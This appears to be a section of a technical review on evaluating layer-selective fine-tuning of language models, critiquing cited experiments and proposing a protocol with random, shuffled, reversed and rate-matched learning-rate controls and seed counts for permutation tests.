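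Testing every possible set of layers is impossible for most language models, as there are about 10.5 million ways to choose 8 of 32 layers, so the practical substitute is to test random sets. A chosen set that is no better than random would beat all $n$ random sets with probability $1/(n+1)$, so reaching the 5% level takes 19 random sets. FLoE used one and ILA used two. A few random sets can give a rough idea of the average advantage, but they can't show that a choice is unusually good.

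### Random and reversed choices in language models

In a scheduling task, adapting random layers worked as well as adapting the most active ones. Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to schedule jobs under limits on time and resources, with LoRA adapters on 8 of its 36 layers. Average accuracy over three seeds was 39.8% with adapters on the layers most active on the task and 40.7% with adapters on random layers.

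This is weak evidence that the choice of layers doesn't matter. Each evaluation had at most 30 problems, so the difference is less than one answer across all three seeds. Results varied between seeds by about 3 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points. The chosen layers were also 28 to 35, the last eight if numbering starts at 0. Hidden states tend to grow as layers add to the residual stream, so a score based on activity may favour late layers whatever the task.

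A reversed control trains the layers with the lowest scores. Fuad and Qian included one in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026), where they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-11B Vision to estimate floodwater depth in street images. Eight of the model's 40 layers feed image information into the language model. Fuad and Qian scored these eight by combining five measures, such as how much each layer had changed in an earlier fine-tuning run, and then trained adapters on four sets of layers.

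| Layers trained | Trainable weights (millions) | Average error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 18, 23, 28, 33, 38 | 12.4 | 3.53 |
| 8, 18, 23, 33, 38 | 10.3 | 3.97 |
| 18, 23, 38 | 6.2 | 4.41 |
| 3, 13 (reversed) | 4.1 | 6.07 |

The reversed set had the largest error but also the fewest layers. Among the other three sets, the error rose as the number of layers fell, and extending that trend to two layers gives about 4.7 cm. The remaining 1.4 cm of the reversed set's error might come from training the wrong layers, although the trend may not be a straight line. Fuad and Qian describe layers 3 and 13 as having the two lowest scores, but layer 8 scored below layer 13, and they included layer 8 in two of the chosen sets. A fairer test would compare layers 3 and 8 with layers 18 and 23, the two highest scorers. Eight layers give only 28 pairs, so testing them all would be feasible.

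The follow-up paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), has no reversed or random set. Fuad, Qian and Zhu chose sets of five and six layers by testing combinations on validation data. The five-layer set includes layer 8, which ranked seventh, and leaves out layer 28, which ranked third. The results are therefore better evidence about the search than about the scores. Both sets gave an error of about 0.8 cm. A model with adapters in all 40 layers had half that error, with roughly seven to eight times as many trainable weights.

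Sampling layers by score often beat sampling them at random in experiments by Tian and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, but the methods they compared also differed in other ways. Comparing GRASS with a version whose scores were shuffled between layers would have been cleaner, because shuffling keeps the uneven sampling and removes only the information about which layers matter.

### A test protocol

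1. Choose tests for the new task and for the abilities to keep, and run the original model on both. Use separate data to score the layers and tune the settings. Allow enough tokens for complete answers, since a short limit turned losses into apparent gains in an earlier evaluation by Labiosa and colleagues.
2. Tune the uniform learning rate. If the best rate is the lowest or highest one tested, extend the range.
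3. Tune the scheme's base rate with the same number of trials.
4. Run the rate-matched control at the scheme's average rate, weighted by layer size.
5. Tune depth decay, including a factor of 1.
6. Shuffle the multipliers between layers several times, and reverse them once.
7. For a freezing mask, also train random sets of equal size, measured in trainable weights. Include the first and last layers, because the first layers often did as well as the chosen ones in Adaptive-LoRA's own controls.
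8. Repeat the main comparisons with at least five seeds.
9. Report the results on the new task and on the old abilities together.

Five seeds per method are a useful minimum for an exact permutation test, which counts how many ways of relabelling the runs would give a difference at least as large as the one observed. With three runs per method, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.1, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With five, it can reach 0.008.

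Short runs can reduce the compute needed for early screening, but they predict the size of a gain poorly. Vysyaraju and colleagues reran three strategies on each of six architectures for ten epochs instead of one. The ranking stayed the same in five architectures, but the average effect relative to the uniform run fell from +1.9 points to −2.6.

Testing only the new task can miss a scheme's main effect. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on maths, ordinary LoRA, two penalty methods and their own selection of layers all scored within 1.7 points on maths, but their common-sense scores differed by up to 14.3 points. A lower learning rate for ordinary LoRA might also have preserved more common-sense performance, so the comparison should include several uniform rates, each scored on both tests. A layer-wise scheme has an advantage only if no uniform rate does as well on both.

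### The protocol applied to min-max multipliers

In the six-layer example, the min-max scheme freezes layers 1 and 6 and trains the other four at different rates. The table gives multipliers for the scheme and its controls. Every row averages 0.39, assuming the layers are the same size.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scheme | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
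| Rate-matched control | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Depth decay, factor 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Reversed scores | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| One random shuffle | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Same frozen layers, equal rates | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Random frozen layers, equal rates | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

The reversed run gives the lowest multipliers to the layers with the highest scores. Layers 1 and 6 are tied, so they share the average of the top two multipliers. Replacing each multiplier $m_l$ with $1 - m_l$ would also reverse the order, but it would raise the average multiplier to 0.61 and bring back the confound.

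The two runs with equal rates separate the effect of the mask from that of the graded multipliers. If freezing layers 1 and 6 and training the rest at equal rates works as well as the full scheme, then grading the rates of layers 2 to 5 by their scores does not improve the result. A six-layer model has only 15 possible pairs of layers to freeze, so every pair could be tested.

For these multipliers, the power mean with an exponent of 0.35 is 0.16, because the two frozen layers lower it so much. That exponent may not apply to fine-tuning, but adding a second uniform control at $0.16\eta$ takes just one more set of runs. If this control matches the scheme, slower training could explain the result even when the scheme beats the control at $0.39\eta$.

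All these rates depend on $\eta$, the scheme's base rate. If tuning doubles the base rate, the rate-matched control's rate also doubles, from $0.39\eta$ to $0.78\eta$, where $\eta$ is the old base rate. The tuned uniform run is a separate comparison, and its rate is not tied to $\eta$.

### Which results support which claims

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The scheme beats a uniform run at $\eta$ but not at $0.39\eta$ | The base rate was too high |
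| It beats the control at $0.39\eta$ but not the tuned uniform run | Uneven rates help at that average rate, but the scheme isn't worth using for this task |
| It beats the tuned uniform run, but shuffled multipliers do as well | Uneven rates or freezing help, and the scores don't |
| It beats the shuffled multipliers but not tuned depth decay | The scores contain some information, but a rule based on position is enough |
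| It beats the tuned uniform run, depth decay and nearly all shuffles | The scores help choose where to train |
| The reversed multipliers beat the scheme | The scheme uses the scores in the wrong direction |
| It matches the best uniform run on the new task and keeps more of the old abilities than any uniform rate that learns as much | The scheme protects old abilities better than slower training does |

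Shuffled multipliers are a better control than reversed ones for measuring what the scores contribute. In the pretraining experiment by He et al., reversing the multipliers raised perplexity about ten times as much as assigning them at random did. A comparison with the reversed schedule alone would have greatly exaggerated the value of the scores.
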